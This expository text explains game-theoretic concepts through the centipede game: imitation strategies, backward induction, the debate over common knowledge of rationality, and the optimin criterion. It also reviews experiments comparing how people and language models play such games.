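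The opponent's lead can grow without limit only if the relative payoff game contains something like rock-paper-scissors, meaning a set of actions in which each one loses to another. Otherwise the copier eventually reaches an action that the opponent can't beat. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. An opponent who drives straight at a swerving copier leads by 3 after one round. The copier then drives straight in every later round, and the opponent can keep the lead only by doing the same. After 100 rounds the opponent has won by 4 to 1, whereas two drivers who always swerved would have 300 each.

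The same thing happens in the centipede contest when the copier begins by always continuing and, after each loss, adopts the strategy that beat it.

| Contest | Opponent stops at | Copier stops at | Opponent's total | Copier's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Node 4 | Never | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | Nodes 3 and 4 | Node 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | Nodes 2 and 3 | Nodes 3 and 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | Nodes 1 and 2 | Nodes 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 |
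| 5 | Nodes 1 and 2 | Nodes 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |

The opponent wins four times by stopping one node earlier each time, until neither player can stop any earlier. The resulting 16-point lead is the largest the opponent can ever have. But the opponent has only 39 points after five contests, compared with the 55 it would have had if both players had always continued.

In *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013), Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper study a player who always copies the opponent's last action, regardless of who earned more. They call this rule "essentially unbeatable" if the opponent's total lead never exceeds the largest lead possible in one round. This holds exactly when each action *x* has a fixed strength *f*(*x*), so that the lead from playing *x* against *y* in one round is Δ(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*). Because the copier always plays the opponent's previous action, the strengths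 cancel across rounds, and the opponent's total lead is the strength of their last action minus the strength of the copier's first. All symmetric games with two actions, including chicken, have this property. The centipede contest does not, because the opponent's total lead can reach 16 even though no single contest gives a lead above 4.

Later work connects imitation with fair zero-determinant strategies, which force both players' long-run average payoffs to be equal whatever the other player does. Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, extends the results on imitation to games with many players. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, considers a player who copies someone in the same role in a separate, identical game and wants to do at least as well as that person. Copying guarantees this only if the payoff from each action doesn't depend on what anyone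 else does. The centipede game fails this condition because the payoff to a first mover who continues depends on what the second mover does. The result suggests that copying alone can rarely guarantee that a player does as well as someone in the same role.

All these guarantees concern the difference between the two players' payoffs, so a strategy can be unbeatable and still give its user a very low payoff. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) instead compares a player's payoffs with those in a Nash equilibrium.

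### Scoring the quality of play

Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, proposes another measure, the game intelligence score. A reference program evaluates every move a player makes. The player's point loss is the sum, over all their moves, of the value of the best move minus the value of the move they chose. The raw score is

result − point loss.

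Ismail then converts raw scores to a scale on which the average person gets 100 and the standard deviation is 15, as in many IQ tests.

He applied this to almost 22 million chess games. Magnus Carlsen had the highest average in world championship games, at 161, with a point loss of 0.41 per game. Viswanathan Anand had a slightly lower point loss, 0.40, but scored 159. Ismail infers that Carlsen's style led his opponents to make more mistakes. Among programs, Stockfish came first with 172. Its point loss was negative, which Ismail takes to mean that it was stronger than the programs used to evaluate it.

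Ismail intends the score for non-zero-sum games as well, where it has two advantages over his definitions of outperforming. First, both players can score well in the same game, because the score compares each of them with other people in the same position instead of with the opponent. Second, the unit of payoff doesn't matter if we standardise the scores separately for each seat, because rescaling a seat's payoffs changes everyone's raw scores there in the same way.

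However, the score depends heavily on which reference program is used to count mistakes. A program that works backward from the end of the centipede game predicts that every player will stop, so it counts each decision to continue as a mistake and deducts 1 point. If both players always continue, the first mover's raw score is 6 − 2 = 4 and the second mover's is 5 − 2 = 3. If the first mover stops at once, the scores are only 2 and 1, although neither player has made a mistake by the program's standard. If the program instead predicts that everyone will continue, it values continuing at node 1 at 6, so a first mover who stops there loses 4 points and scores 2 − 4 = −2.

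In chess, there is good reason to trust the program because the best engines beat every human. We have no similar record for choosing a program to evaluate play in the centipede game, because the value of continuing depends on what the other player will do. The program's strength also limits its use for evaluating a superhuman machine. Ismail notes that players stronger than the reference program may be able to raise their expected scores by deliberately choosing moves they know to be worse.

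## Best responses, equilibrium and reasoning backwards

Whether continuing is a mistake in the centipede game depends on what the other player will do next. Game theorists usually predict this by assuming that each player responds as well as possible to the other and finding the pairs of strategies that fit this assumption.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A strategy *s*ᵢ is a best response to the other player's strategy *s*ⱼ if no other strategy would give player *i* a higher payoff against it:

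*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) for every strategy *t*ᵢ of player *i*.

Suppose the second mover plans to continue at node 2 and stop at node 4. The first mover gets a payoff of 2 by stopping at node 1, a payoff of 4 by stopping at node 3, and a payoff of 3 by never stopping, so the best response is to stop at node 3. A player can have several best responses. If the first mover stops at node 1, the second mover gets 1 whatever they planned, so all four of their strategies are best responses.

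A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. We can look for one by starting with two players who never stop and letting them take turns improving their strategies. The second mover gets 6 instead of 5 by stopping at node 4. The first mover's best response is to stop at node 3. The second mover then does best by stopping at node 2, and the first mover by stopping at node 1. After that, neither can gain by changing strategy.

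In every pure Nash equilibrium, the first mover stops at node 1 and the second mover plans to stop at node 2. Their plans for nodes 3 and 4 can be anything, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such equilibria, all with payoffs of (2,1).

Randomising adds infinitely many equilibria but no new outcome. For example, if the second mover would stop at node 4, stopping at node 2 with probability 2/3 is enough to keep the first mover from gaining by continuing at node 1. Continuing is then worth at most 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, which the first mover can get by stopping. Play never gets past node 1 in any equilibrium. If it sometimes did, there would be a furthest ending that it reached. The player who last chose to continue before that ending would have received exactly 1 more by stopping instead, so that player's strategy would not be a best response.

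### Subgames and plans that make sense everywhere

A subgame consists of a decision node and everything that can follow it. With perfect information, every decision node starts a subgame, so the centipede game has four subgames, including the whole game. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a pair of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Only one of the four pure equilibria is subgame-perfect.

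| First mover's strategy | Second mover's strategy | Where a player would do better to change |
|---|---|---|
| S.S | S.S | Nowhere |
| S.S | S.C | Node 4: the second mover would get 5 instead of 6 |
| S.C | S.S | Node 3: the first mover would get 3 instead of 4 |
| S.C | S.C | Node 4: the second mover would get 5 instead of 6 |

The four equilibria differ only at nodes that play never reaches, so the test doesn't change the predicted result here. It does in the earlier game between two firms, where the equilibrium with payoffs of (1,3) depends on the follower's plan to choose high output whatever the leader does. If the leader chose high output, the follower would get 0 by carrying out the plan and 1 by choosing low output. The plan is therefore an empty threat unless something binds the follower to it. Only the equilibrium with payoffs of (3,1) is subgame-perfect.

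### Backward induction

Backward induction finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium by solving the last decisions first. Once we know what a player would do at a node, we replace the node with the payoffs that follow from that choice and move one step back.

| Node | Player | Payoff from stopping | Payoff from continuing | Choice | Payoffs from this node on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Second mover | 6 | 5 | Stop | (3,6) |
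| 3 | First mover | 4 | 3 | Stop | (4,3) |
| 2 | Second mover | 4 | 3 | Stop | (1,4) |
| 1 | First mover | 2 | 1 | Stop | (2,1) |

The same method proves that every finite game with perfect information and no chance moves has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. The proof is by induction on the length of the longest possible course of play. In a game with a single move, the player who moves picks an action that gives them their highest payoff, and this choice is an equilibrium.

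Now suppose the claim holds for all games of up to *n* moves, and take a game of *n* + 1 moves in which player *i* moves first. Each action *a* at the root leads either to an ending or to a smaller game, which has a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium by assumption. Let *v*(*a*) be the payoffs at that ending or in that equilibrium. Player *i* chooses an action *a*\* that maximizes *vᵢ*(*a*), and after the first move both players follow the equilibria of the smaller games.

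By assumption, neither player can gain by changing strategy in a subgame that starts after the root. In the whole game, the other player can affect only what happens after *a*\*, and already plays a best response there. If player *i* chooses a different first action *a*, then *i* gets at most *vᵢ*(*a*) even by changing later moves, because *i* already plays a best response in the subgame after *a*. This is no more than *vᵢ*(*a*\*). Randomising can't help either, because it only averages these payoffs. The strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

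The proof requires finite action sets, because otherwise a best action may not exist. For example, if a player names a number below 1 and receives that number as their payoff, they could always have named a higher one. The proof also requires perfect information, so that the game after each first action can be solved separately. We can't do this in rock-paper-scissors, which has no pure equilibrium.

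In chess, the theorem implies that either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw, but it doesn't establish which.

### When a player is indifferent

If no player is indifferent between any two endings, every step of backward induction has only one best action, so there is only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. There can be several if a player is indifferent between two endings.

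Suppose the first mover can end the game with payoffs of (2,2) or let the second mover choose between (3,1) and (0,1). The second mover gets 1 either way. The first mover lets them choose if they would pick (3,1), and ends the game if they would pick (0,1). Both cases are subgame-perfect equilibria. *On “Indifference” and Backward Induction* (2023) uses the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" for the choices of an indifferent player. Here the second mover benefits from a reputation for being unfriendly, since they get 2 if the first mover expects the unfriendly choice and 1 otherwise.

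A tie can matter even more in the centipede game. Suppose the second mover gets 6 instead of 5 when nobody stops, which makes them indifferent at node 4. If they stop there, working backwards still gives (2,1). If they continue, both players get 6, because continuing is also better at every earlier node. The first mover gets 6 instead of 4 by continuing at node 3, the second mover gets 6 instead of 4 at node 2, and the first mover gets 6 instead of 2 at node 1.

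In a zero-sum game, it doesn't matter how a player breaks a tie between equally good moves, because when one player is indifferent between two endings, so is the other. A chess program can therefore pick whichever of the tied moves comes first in its list. In a general-sum game, the same tie-breaking rule may change the other player's payoff. It can also change the program's own payoff, because the other player may move differently earlier in the game if they anticipate how the program will break the tie.

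### The cost of looking at everything

Backward induction visits each node once, so the 40-node centipede game takes only 40 comparisons. Most game trees branch much more. Cohen-Solal (2025), in *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games*, puts the number of possible chess matches at about 10¹²⁰. A computer that examined a billion billion matches per second would need 10¹⁰² seconds to get through them all, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

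Game programs therefore build only part of the tree, estimate the value of the positions where they stop looking, and work backwards from those estimates. In zero-sum games, they can also skip much of the tree by alpha-beta pruning. Suppose White has found a move worth 3 and is examining another. If Black has a reply that holds White to 2, the second move is worth at most 2, so the program doesn't need to look at Black's other replies. Pruning leads to the same strategy as the full search. However, as Cohen-Solal points out, the work still grows exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead.

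This shortcut can give the wrong answer in a general-sum game. Suppose the payoffs when nobody stops in the centipede game are (6,7) instead of (6,5). The second mover now prefers to continue at node 4, and working backwards leads both players to continue throughout. A program that prunes as in chess first finds that stopping at node 1 gives the first mover 2, and then that the second mover can hold the first mover to 1 by stopping at node 2. It therefore skips the rest of the tree, including the ending both players like best, and stops at once. This pruning relies on the fact that in chess a reply that is bad for White is good for Black, so White has to expect it. Stopping at node 2 is worse for both players than continuing, so a rational second mover wouldn't do it.

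Some pruning is still possible if the total payoff has a known upper limit. In the changed game the total never exceeds 13, and the second mover can get at least 4 at node 2, so the first mover can get at most 9 by continuing. Stopping at node 1 is worth only 2 to the first mover, so the program has to keep searching. If stopping were worth 10, the program could rule out continuing without searching further.

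The same problem arises in games with more than two players. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) compares methods for solving such games. The basic method, Maxⁿ, applies backward induction to a partial tree, with each player maximising their own payoff, and it can't use alpha-beta pruning. Paranoid search can use pruning because it assumes that all the opponents have joined forces against the program, but this assumption can make its play too cautious. With two players, Paranoid search is the same worst-case reasoning that stops at node 1. A third method considers only the *k* actions that seem best at each node, which may exclude the right one.

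Cohen-Solal's own method repeatedly extends the most promising sequence of moves by one move, instead of searching every sequence to the same depth. With ten seconds per move, it had the best average results across eight games for three or four players. The experiment counted only wins, draws and losses, so it doesn't show how well the method finds results that benefit everyone. Cohen-Solal notes that maximising one's own payoff may not be the best approach in such games, where the aim is to finish ahead of the others.

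### Do rational players have to reason backwards?

Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that play follows the backward-induction path if the players' rationality is common knowledge. For a game without ties, his argument rests on four premises:

1. The players know the tree and both players' payoffs.
2. Each player has a strategy that covers all their nodes, and knows what it is.
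3. Each player is rational at each of their nodes, even those they know play won't reach. This means that they don't know of another strategy that would give them more from that node on.
4. When play starts, the third premise is common knowledge. Both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

In the centipede game, the second mover is rational at node 4, so plans to stop there. The first mover knows this and plans to stop at node 3. The second mover knows that the first mover knows it, and plans to stop at node 2. With one more layer of knowledge, the first mover stops at node 1. The argument takes three layers of knowledge in the four-node game and 39 in the 40-node game. Common knowledge provides enough layers for a game of any length.

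Ken Binmore had questioned such reasoning since 1987. His *Rationality and Backward Induction* argues that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies once someone had departed from the expected path. Suppose the first mover continues at node 1. Under Aumann's premises this can't happen, so the second mover has to give up at least one belief, and may conclude that the first mover is the sort of player who continues. If the first mover will continue at node 3 with probability *r*, continuing at node 2 and stopping at node 4 is worth 3(1 − *r*) + 6*r* = 3 + 3*r* to the second mover, which is more than the 4 from stopping at node 2 if *r* is above one third. A rational first mover who expects the second mover to think this way has a good reason to continue at node 1, since the first mover can then stop at node 3 and get 4 instead of 2.

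Philip Reny showed that in many games common knowledge of rationality can't hold after every possible move. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* describes a similar problem, in which assuming common knowledge makes the theory of the game inconsistent at some information set, and argues that backward induction doesn't need that assumption. In the centipede game, less knowledge can avoid the inconsistency. If the players have only the layers of knowledge about rationality that backward induction needs, a second mover who sees the first mover continue can infer that the first mover lacked the outermost layer. The second mover can still expect a stop at node 3, and so stops at node 2. Common knowledge rules out this explanation of the first mover's choice.

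Robert Stalnaker's objection concerns what it means to say that a player *would* be rational at a node that play doesn't reach. In one three-node game, the first mover decides at nodes 1 and 3, and the other player decides at node 2. Stopping gives payoffs of (2,2) at node 1, (1,1) at node 2 and (0,0) at node 3, while never stopping gives (3,3). Backward induction leads both players to continue at every node.

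Suppose instead that the first mover plans to stop at node 1 but would continue at node 3, while the second mover plans to stop at node 2. Given the second mover's plan, the first mover is right to stop and take 2, since continuing would yield only 1. The second mover knows the first mover's strategy, so would be surprised to reach node 2. The second mover might then decide that the first mover is irrational and would stop at node 3, where both get 0. Given that belief, the second mover's rational choice is to stop at node 2 and take 1.

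By Stalnaker's definition, both players are therefore rational at every node, and this can be common knowledge, even though they get 2 each instead of 3. Aumann judges the second mover's plan by what the second mover knows at the start. That includes the fact that the first mover would continue at node 3, so planning to stop at node 2 is irrational. Both results are mathematically correct, because they use different definitions of rationality at an unreached node. Stalnaker's definition seems better for predicting what someone would do if they reached node 2, because by then they would have seen the surprising move.

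Much of the debate about the centipede game concerns the simpler argument that if the first mover continued at node 1, this would violate common knowledge of rationality and so remove the basis for stopping there. Aumann considers this argument unsound, and his note on the centipede game also gives a proof that avoids the problem. The proof assumes only that players choose rationally at the nodes they actually reach, and that this is common knowledge at the start. Suppose that node 3 is the last node reached in any course of play compatible with this assumption. In a course of play that reaches node 3, the second mover continued at node 2 knowing that play would go no further than node 3, where they would get 3. Stopping would have given them 4, so continuing was irrational at a node that play reached. The same argument rules out every other last node except node 1.

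The proof requires judging each choice by what the player knows on reaching the node. A weaker definition of rationality uses only what the player knew at the start of the game. Aumann gives a three-node example in which rationality is common knowledge in this weaker sense, yet both players continue at their first nodes. At the start, the second mover isn't sure what the first mover would do at node 3, so stopping at node 2 isn't clearly better than continuing. By the time play reaches node 2, the second mover knows that the first mover will stop at node 3, so continuing is a mistake, but the weaker definition doesn't count it as one.

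The new proof avoids the dispute over the predicted result in the centipede game, but Aumann acknowledges that the weaker assumption about reached nodes is not enough in every game. The proof also doesn't help a second mover who has just seen the first mover continue, because that move shows the assumption was false. Binmore later argued in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is reinterpreted. The choice at node 2 matters in practice because most people do continue at node 1. The second mover then has to judge how this particular opponent behaves, which common knowledge of rationality can't reveal.

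### Optimin

Ismail proposes the optimin criterion as an alternative to equilibrium in *Super-Nash Performance* (*International Economic Review*, 2025). It starts from a pair of strategies that the players might tacitly agree on but are not bound to. Each player's minimum is the least they could get by keeping to the agreement if the other player either keeps to it too or changes strategy in a way that raises their own payoff. A pair is an optimin if no other pair raises one player's minimum without lowering the other's.

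The table below gives the minimum payoffs for pure strategies in the centipede game, with the first mover's strategies as rows and the second mover's as columns.

| | S | C.S | C.C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **C.S** | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **C.C** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 |

If both players agree never to stop, the second mover can gain only by stopping at node 4, which would give the first mover 3, so the first mover's minimum is 3. The first mover already gets the highest possible payoff and cannot gain by changing strategy, so the second mover's minimum is 5. No other pair in the table gives either player a higher minimum, so never stopping is the only optimin. Ismail shows that this holds for every centipede game of this type with an even number of nodes, if there are at least four. With 40 nodes, the minimum payoffs are (39,41), compared with (2,1) in equilibrium.

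*Super-Nash Performance* takes its title from a theorem that for every Nash equilibrium, some optimin guarantees each player at least their equilibrium payoff, even if the other player makes a profitable change. Neither player can profit by changing strategy alone in an equilibrium, so each player's minimum there is their payoff. If the equilibrium is not itself an optimin, some optimin gives at least one player a higher minimum and neither player a lower one. The improvement can be zero, as in two-person zero-sum games, where optimin coincides with Nash equilibrium, and in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where both lead to mutual defection.

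The guarantee is meant to distinguish sensible cooperation from naive cooperation. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* points out that two AI systems that always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma earn more than they would in equilibrium, but would do badly against an opponent that defects. This is a good reason to test a cooperative system against opponents that try to exploit it.

King's College London quoted Ismail as calling optimin "the 'best' achievable solution among all possible solutions". Optimin is the best only by the standard in its own definition, and there are several reasons to doubt that standard.

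Ismail's 2023 calculation for the centipede game leaves out random strategies, which the definition of an optimin allows. If the first mover never stops, the second mover can stop at node 2 with probability 0.49 and otherwise at node 4. The second mover then gets 0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 6 = 5.02, slightly more than the 5 from never stopping, while the first mover gets 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 3 = 2.02. The agreement never to stop therefore guarantees the first mover only about 2, not 3. Both players have higher minimums, 8/3 and 17/3, if the first mover never stops and the second mover stops only at node 4, with probability 2/3, so never stopping is not an optimin once players can randomise.

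Optimin's prescriptions can also conflict as play proceeds. Under the pure-strategy version, the second mover should plan at the start to continue at node 4. But when we apply optimin to the subgame that starts at node 4, the same player should stop, because 6 is more than 5. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such conflicts. A player also needs to know which agreement the other has in mind, since some games have several optimins. Ismail leaves open how players would reason their way to one, and notes that the same problem is unsolved for Nash equilibrium.

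The most serious problem is that the guarantee covers only changes that would be profitable if the other player kept to the agreement. If the second mover expects the first mover to break the agreement by stopping at node 3, the second mover's best response is to stop at node 2, which gives them 4 instead of 3. A first mover who meant to keep the agreement then gets 1, less than the supposed guarantee of 3 and less than the 2 they could have had by stopping at once.

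## How people and language models play these games

Since the early 1990s, economists have paid volunteers to play centipede games to see how people behave in them. More recently, researchers have tested language models, which are programs that generate text one piece at a time. Few experiments have had people and machines play each other.

### People against people

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published the first well-known centipede experiment in 1992. In their game, each decision to continue halves the player's own payoff and multiplies the other player's by eight, so the total doubles. The table shows a six-node version next to a linear game from a recent experiment, with the first mover's payoff listed first.

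| How play ends | Exponential game (pounds) | Linear game (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First mover stops at node 1 | 0.40, 0.10 | 30, 10 |
| Second mover stops at node 2 | 0.20, 0.80 | 20, 60 |
| First mover stops at node 3 | 1.60, 0.40 | 90, 30 |
| Second mover stops at node 4 | 0.80, 3.20 | 40, 120 |
| First mover stops at node 5 | 6.40, 1.60 | 150, 50 |
| Second mover stops at node 6 | 3.20, 12.80 | 60, 180 |
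| Nobody stops | 25.60, 6.40 | 0, 0 or an equal split |

Backward induction predicts that players will stop at node 1 in each of these games. *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* (Pulford, Krockow and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 0.7% of players stopped there in the first six-node experiment. In another early study, 14.5% of players reached the end of the game.

In *Exploring cooperation and competition in the Centipede game through verbal protocol analysis* (Krockow, Colman and Pulford, 2016), 12 students and staff at the University of Leicester thought aloud while playing the exponential game. Each of the six pairs played ten rounds, and the researchers paid them for one round. Only one of the 60 games ended at node 1, and 18 reached the end. Two pairs continued to the end almost every time, two pairs shared the stops fairly evenly, and in the other two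 pairs one player made at least 90% of the stops. Players kept the same partner for all ten rounds, so they could hope that continuing in one round would be rewarded in the next. This probably made them more cooperative than strangers who meet once.

In a systematic review of centipede experiments, Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) found that people cooperate often, except under certain extreme conditions. Cooperation depends heavily on the payoffs, especially how much the pair gains when a player continues and how much that player risks. It also depends on repetition, the number of players and whether groups or individuals decide. *Competitive centipede games* (Krockow, Pulford and Colman, 2015) compared four games and found less cooperation when the last ending paid nothing and when the two players' payoffs were very unequal.

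### The mean stopping node

Researchers often summarise an experiment by its mean stopping node. They number the possible stopping points in order, add one more number for games in which nobody stops, and take the average. In the think-aloud study, the mean was 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Comparing games of different lengths requires a common scale, and a standardised mean is hard to interpret without its formula. Dividing the mean of 5.12 by the seven possible endings gives 0.73, while scoring a stop at node 1 as 0 and never stopping as 1 gives (5.12 − 1)/6, or 0.69. The two methods differ most for players who stop at once, who score 0.14 on the first scale and 0 on the second.

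Ismail uses average results from such experiments in his proof about machines, so it matters how much those averages show about payoffs. In the four-node game, the mean ending node determines the average total payoff but not how the players share it. The total rises by 2 with each later node, so a mean of 3 always gives an average total of 7. If every game ends at node 3, the first mover gets 4 and the second mover 3. If half the games end at node 2 and half at node 4, the first mover averages 2 and the second mover 5.

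In the exponential game, the mean ending node does not determine even the pair's total payoff. If every game ends at node 4, the pair gets £4. If half the games end at node 1 and half reach the end, the mean is still 4, but the pair gets £16.25 on average. Calculating average payoffs therefore requires the whole distribution of endings.

### An experiment with two different endings

*The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) provides such a distribution for the linear game. The researchers recruited people online in mid-2025. If nobody stopped, both players got nothing in one version, played by 164 people, and split the final amount equally in the other, played by 162. Everyone played two rounds in the same seat, with a different partner each time. The researchers paid for one of the rounds at £1 per 100 points, so the best result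 was worth only £1.80.

The table gives the probability of each ending according to a statistical model that the researchers fitted to their results.

| Ending | Nothing at the end | Equal split at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Node 2 | 25.9% | 19.3% |
| Node 3 | 26.1% | 10.9% |
| Node 4 | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Node 5 | 7.1% | 10.4% |
| Node 6 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Nobody stops | 0.6% | 24.8% |

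In the version that pays nothing at the end, these figures imply average payoffs of about 54 points for the first mover and 56 for the second. Stopping at once would have given them 30 and 10. In the version that ends with an equal split, the averages are about 71 and 69, assuming each player's share is 120 points, half of the 240 at stake at node 6.

Players in the equal-split version also became more cooperative with experience. The share of games that ended at node 1 fell from 30% in the first round to 15% in the second.

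### Why people continue

Players may continue because they care about the other player's payoff. Suppose a player adds δ times the other player's payoff to their own. In the four-node game, continuing lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so it is worthwhile whenever δ is above one third, even if the other player will stop at the next node. Concern for the other player is the most plausible explanation at the last node, because the second mover no longer has to predict what the other player will do. In the equal-split version of the linear game, about nine in ten of the second movers who reached node 6 gave up the larger share and chose the equal split.

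Saponara and colleagues also measured participants' social value orientation, which describes how much people care about others' payoffs relative to their own. Participants made six choices about how to divide money with a stranger. The score is an angle, calculated from the average amounts they kept and gave:

angle = arctan((average given − 50) / (average kept − 50)).

Someone who on average keeps 100 and gives 50 scores 0°, and someone who keeps 85 and gives 85 scores 45°. Pairs with higher scores tended to end the game later. The review of centipede experiments likewise concludes that concern for others is the most powerful explanation of cooperation.

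The strength of this concern is harder to estimate. Saponara and colleagues fitted a model in which players stop partly at random and successful strategies spread by imitation. The best-fitting strength of concern, δ, was 0.1 for the version with nothing at the end and 0.4 for the version with an equal split. Both groups came from the same online pool, so it seems unlikely that one cared four times as much about strangers as the other. The fitted value probably also reflects other effects of the equal split, such as making a partner's aim easier to guess.

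Caring about the other player's payoff can also mean wanting to beat it. Pulford and colleagues ran two 20-round experiments, with new partners each round, and used instructions to encourage different motives. People who received no such encouragement played much like those encouraged to compete, and differently from those encouraged to maximise their own payoff, which is what game theorists usually assume people do.

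McKelvey and Palfrey proposed a second explanation, that players are unsure whether their opponent is selfish or altruistic. Even a small chance that the opponent is an altruist can be enough to make a selfish player continue. At node 5 of the exponential game, the first mover gets £6.40 by stopping. Continuing gives £25.60 if the second mover also continues and £3.20 otherwise, so it is better on average if the second mover's chance of continuing is above one in seven. In the four-node game, the threshold is one in three. A selfish second mover also has a reason to continue early on, to seem like an altruist. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, players therefore randomise, and they become more likely to stop as the amounts grow.

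A first mover at node 5 should also continue if second movers continue at node 6 by mistake more than one time in seven. Researchers therefore can't tell from how games end whether players expected kindness or mistakes.

The last common explanation is limited foresight. A first mover in the four-node game may realise that the second mover will stop at node 4, and so plan to stop at node 3, without considering how the second mover will respond. Krockow and colleagues cite evidence from several games that most people take only one or two steps of this reasoning. Their own volunteers rarely reasoned backwards aloud. Many continued early in the game simply to keep it going. Cooperative and altruistic motives were most common near the end.

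If limited foresight were the main reason players keep going, people who are good at thinking ahead should stop earlier. Saponara and colleagues found no significant link between behaviour in the game and scores on four short puzzles designed to have tempting wrong answers. Studies of chess players conflict. As Krockow and colleagues report, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found in 2009 that expert players came close to the backward-induction prediction when they played each other, but cooperated more with students. In 2011 Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that chess grandmasters made much the same choices as students.

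The disagreement makes it unsafe to assume that skill at chess leads people to stop early. If the 2009 finding about students held up, it would still be important because it would mean that the same person plays differently against an opponent they consider less rational. Someone who believes a machine is perfectly rational might then stop at once against it but continue with a neighbour.

### Reading a strategy from a language model

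In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave both versions of the linear game to eight language models. Four came from OpenAI, two from Alibaba, and one each from Meta and Google. The researchers compared the models' choices with those of the 164 and 162 people in the earlier experiment.

They did not need to play the game to find out what a model would do. For each node, they wrote a prompt that explained the rules and payoffs, listed the moves that led there, and asked for a one-letter answer, X to stop or Y to continue. Before a language model produces a piece of text, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece. The researchers read the probabilities of X and Y and rescaled them to add up to 1:

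probability of stopping = P(X) / (P(X) + P(Y)).

If a model gives X a probability of 0.72 and Y 0.18, for example, its probability of stopping is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. Repeating this at all six nodes gives a complete behaviour strategy for both players, including at nodes that the model's earlier choices would almost never reach. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives the distribution of endings when the model plays against a copy of itself.

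Without further instructions, the models differed widely. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B were almost certain to stop at most nodes. GPT-5.1 always continued in the equal-split version. In the other version, its probability of stopping rose sharply only in the second half of the game. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always stopped from node 3 onwards. Unlike people, most models behaved similarly in both versions.

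A model that stops at once, as backward induction prescribes, may not have used backward induction. The researchers also gave the models the comprehension test that people had to pass before playing. Most models passed more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3.5-9B passed less than 23% of the time. So two of the three models that almost always stopped often failed to show that they understood the rules.

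### Giving a model a social preference

Saponara and colleagues then tried to make the models behave more like people. They took 56 sets of answers to the money-sharing task from the human sample and put one at a time into the prompt. They presented these answers as the model's own earlier choices, gave the resulting score and told the model to act accordingly. In another variant, they asked the model to predict what a person with those answers would do. They then averaged the results, weighting each set by how common it was among people.

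More generous profiles made the models less likely to stop. The only exception was the last node of the version with nothing at the end, where continuing leaves both players with zero, so even a generous player has good reason to stop. The average gap between the models' stopping probabilities and people's fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in that version, and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the equal-split version. The best results had a gap of about 0.1, and one of them came from GPT-5.4 Mini, which had done badly on the comprehension test. A model can therefore match people's choices without reliably understanding the game.

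In the version with nothing at the end, six of the eight models were further from human behaviour, even with these prompts, than a player who tossed a coin at every node. In the equal-split version, most models were closer to human behaviour than the coin-tossing player.

The averaging method may account for some of the remaining gap. At each node, the researchers averaged over all the profiles, including selfish ones that would mostly have stopped earlier, whereas the human figures include only games that reached the node. Including profiles that would already have stopped makes stopping look too common at later nodes. The same mistake can also arise when converting a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy.

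The results don't show that the models have social preferences of their own. When the models did the money-sharing task without a profile, their scores changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. On average, these scores also had no detectable relation to how the models played the centipede game.

The main limitation is that the models had to answer without reasoning, the text that many models generate to work through a problem first. The researchers turned it off because their method uses the probabilities of the first piece of text in the response. Backward induction over six nodes takes several steps, so reasoning might change the choices considerably. By late 2026, the models tested were no longer among the strongest available.

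*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, some with reasoning, on 38 games. The clearest evidence about backward induction comes from games such as the prisoner's dilemma, played for ten rounds. These are not games of perfect information, because both players choose simultaneously in each round, but a selfish player should still defect in the last round and, by backward induction, in every earlier one.

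Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in about 57% of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that they may not have applied backward induction. The models differ too much to support general claims about how AI plays such games.

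### What these machines would earn from people

The human data can give a rough idea of how a machine would do against people, assuming people play the equal-split version against a machine just as they play it against each other. The table compares a machine that always stops with one that always continues, as GPT-5.1 did. Each total covers one game in each seat, and the equal split is again worth 120 points to each player.

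| Machine's strategy | Machine's total | Human partners' total |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 79 | 32 |
| Always continues | 150 | 211 |

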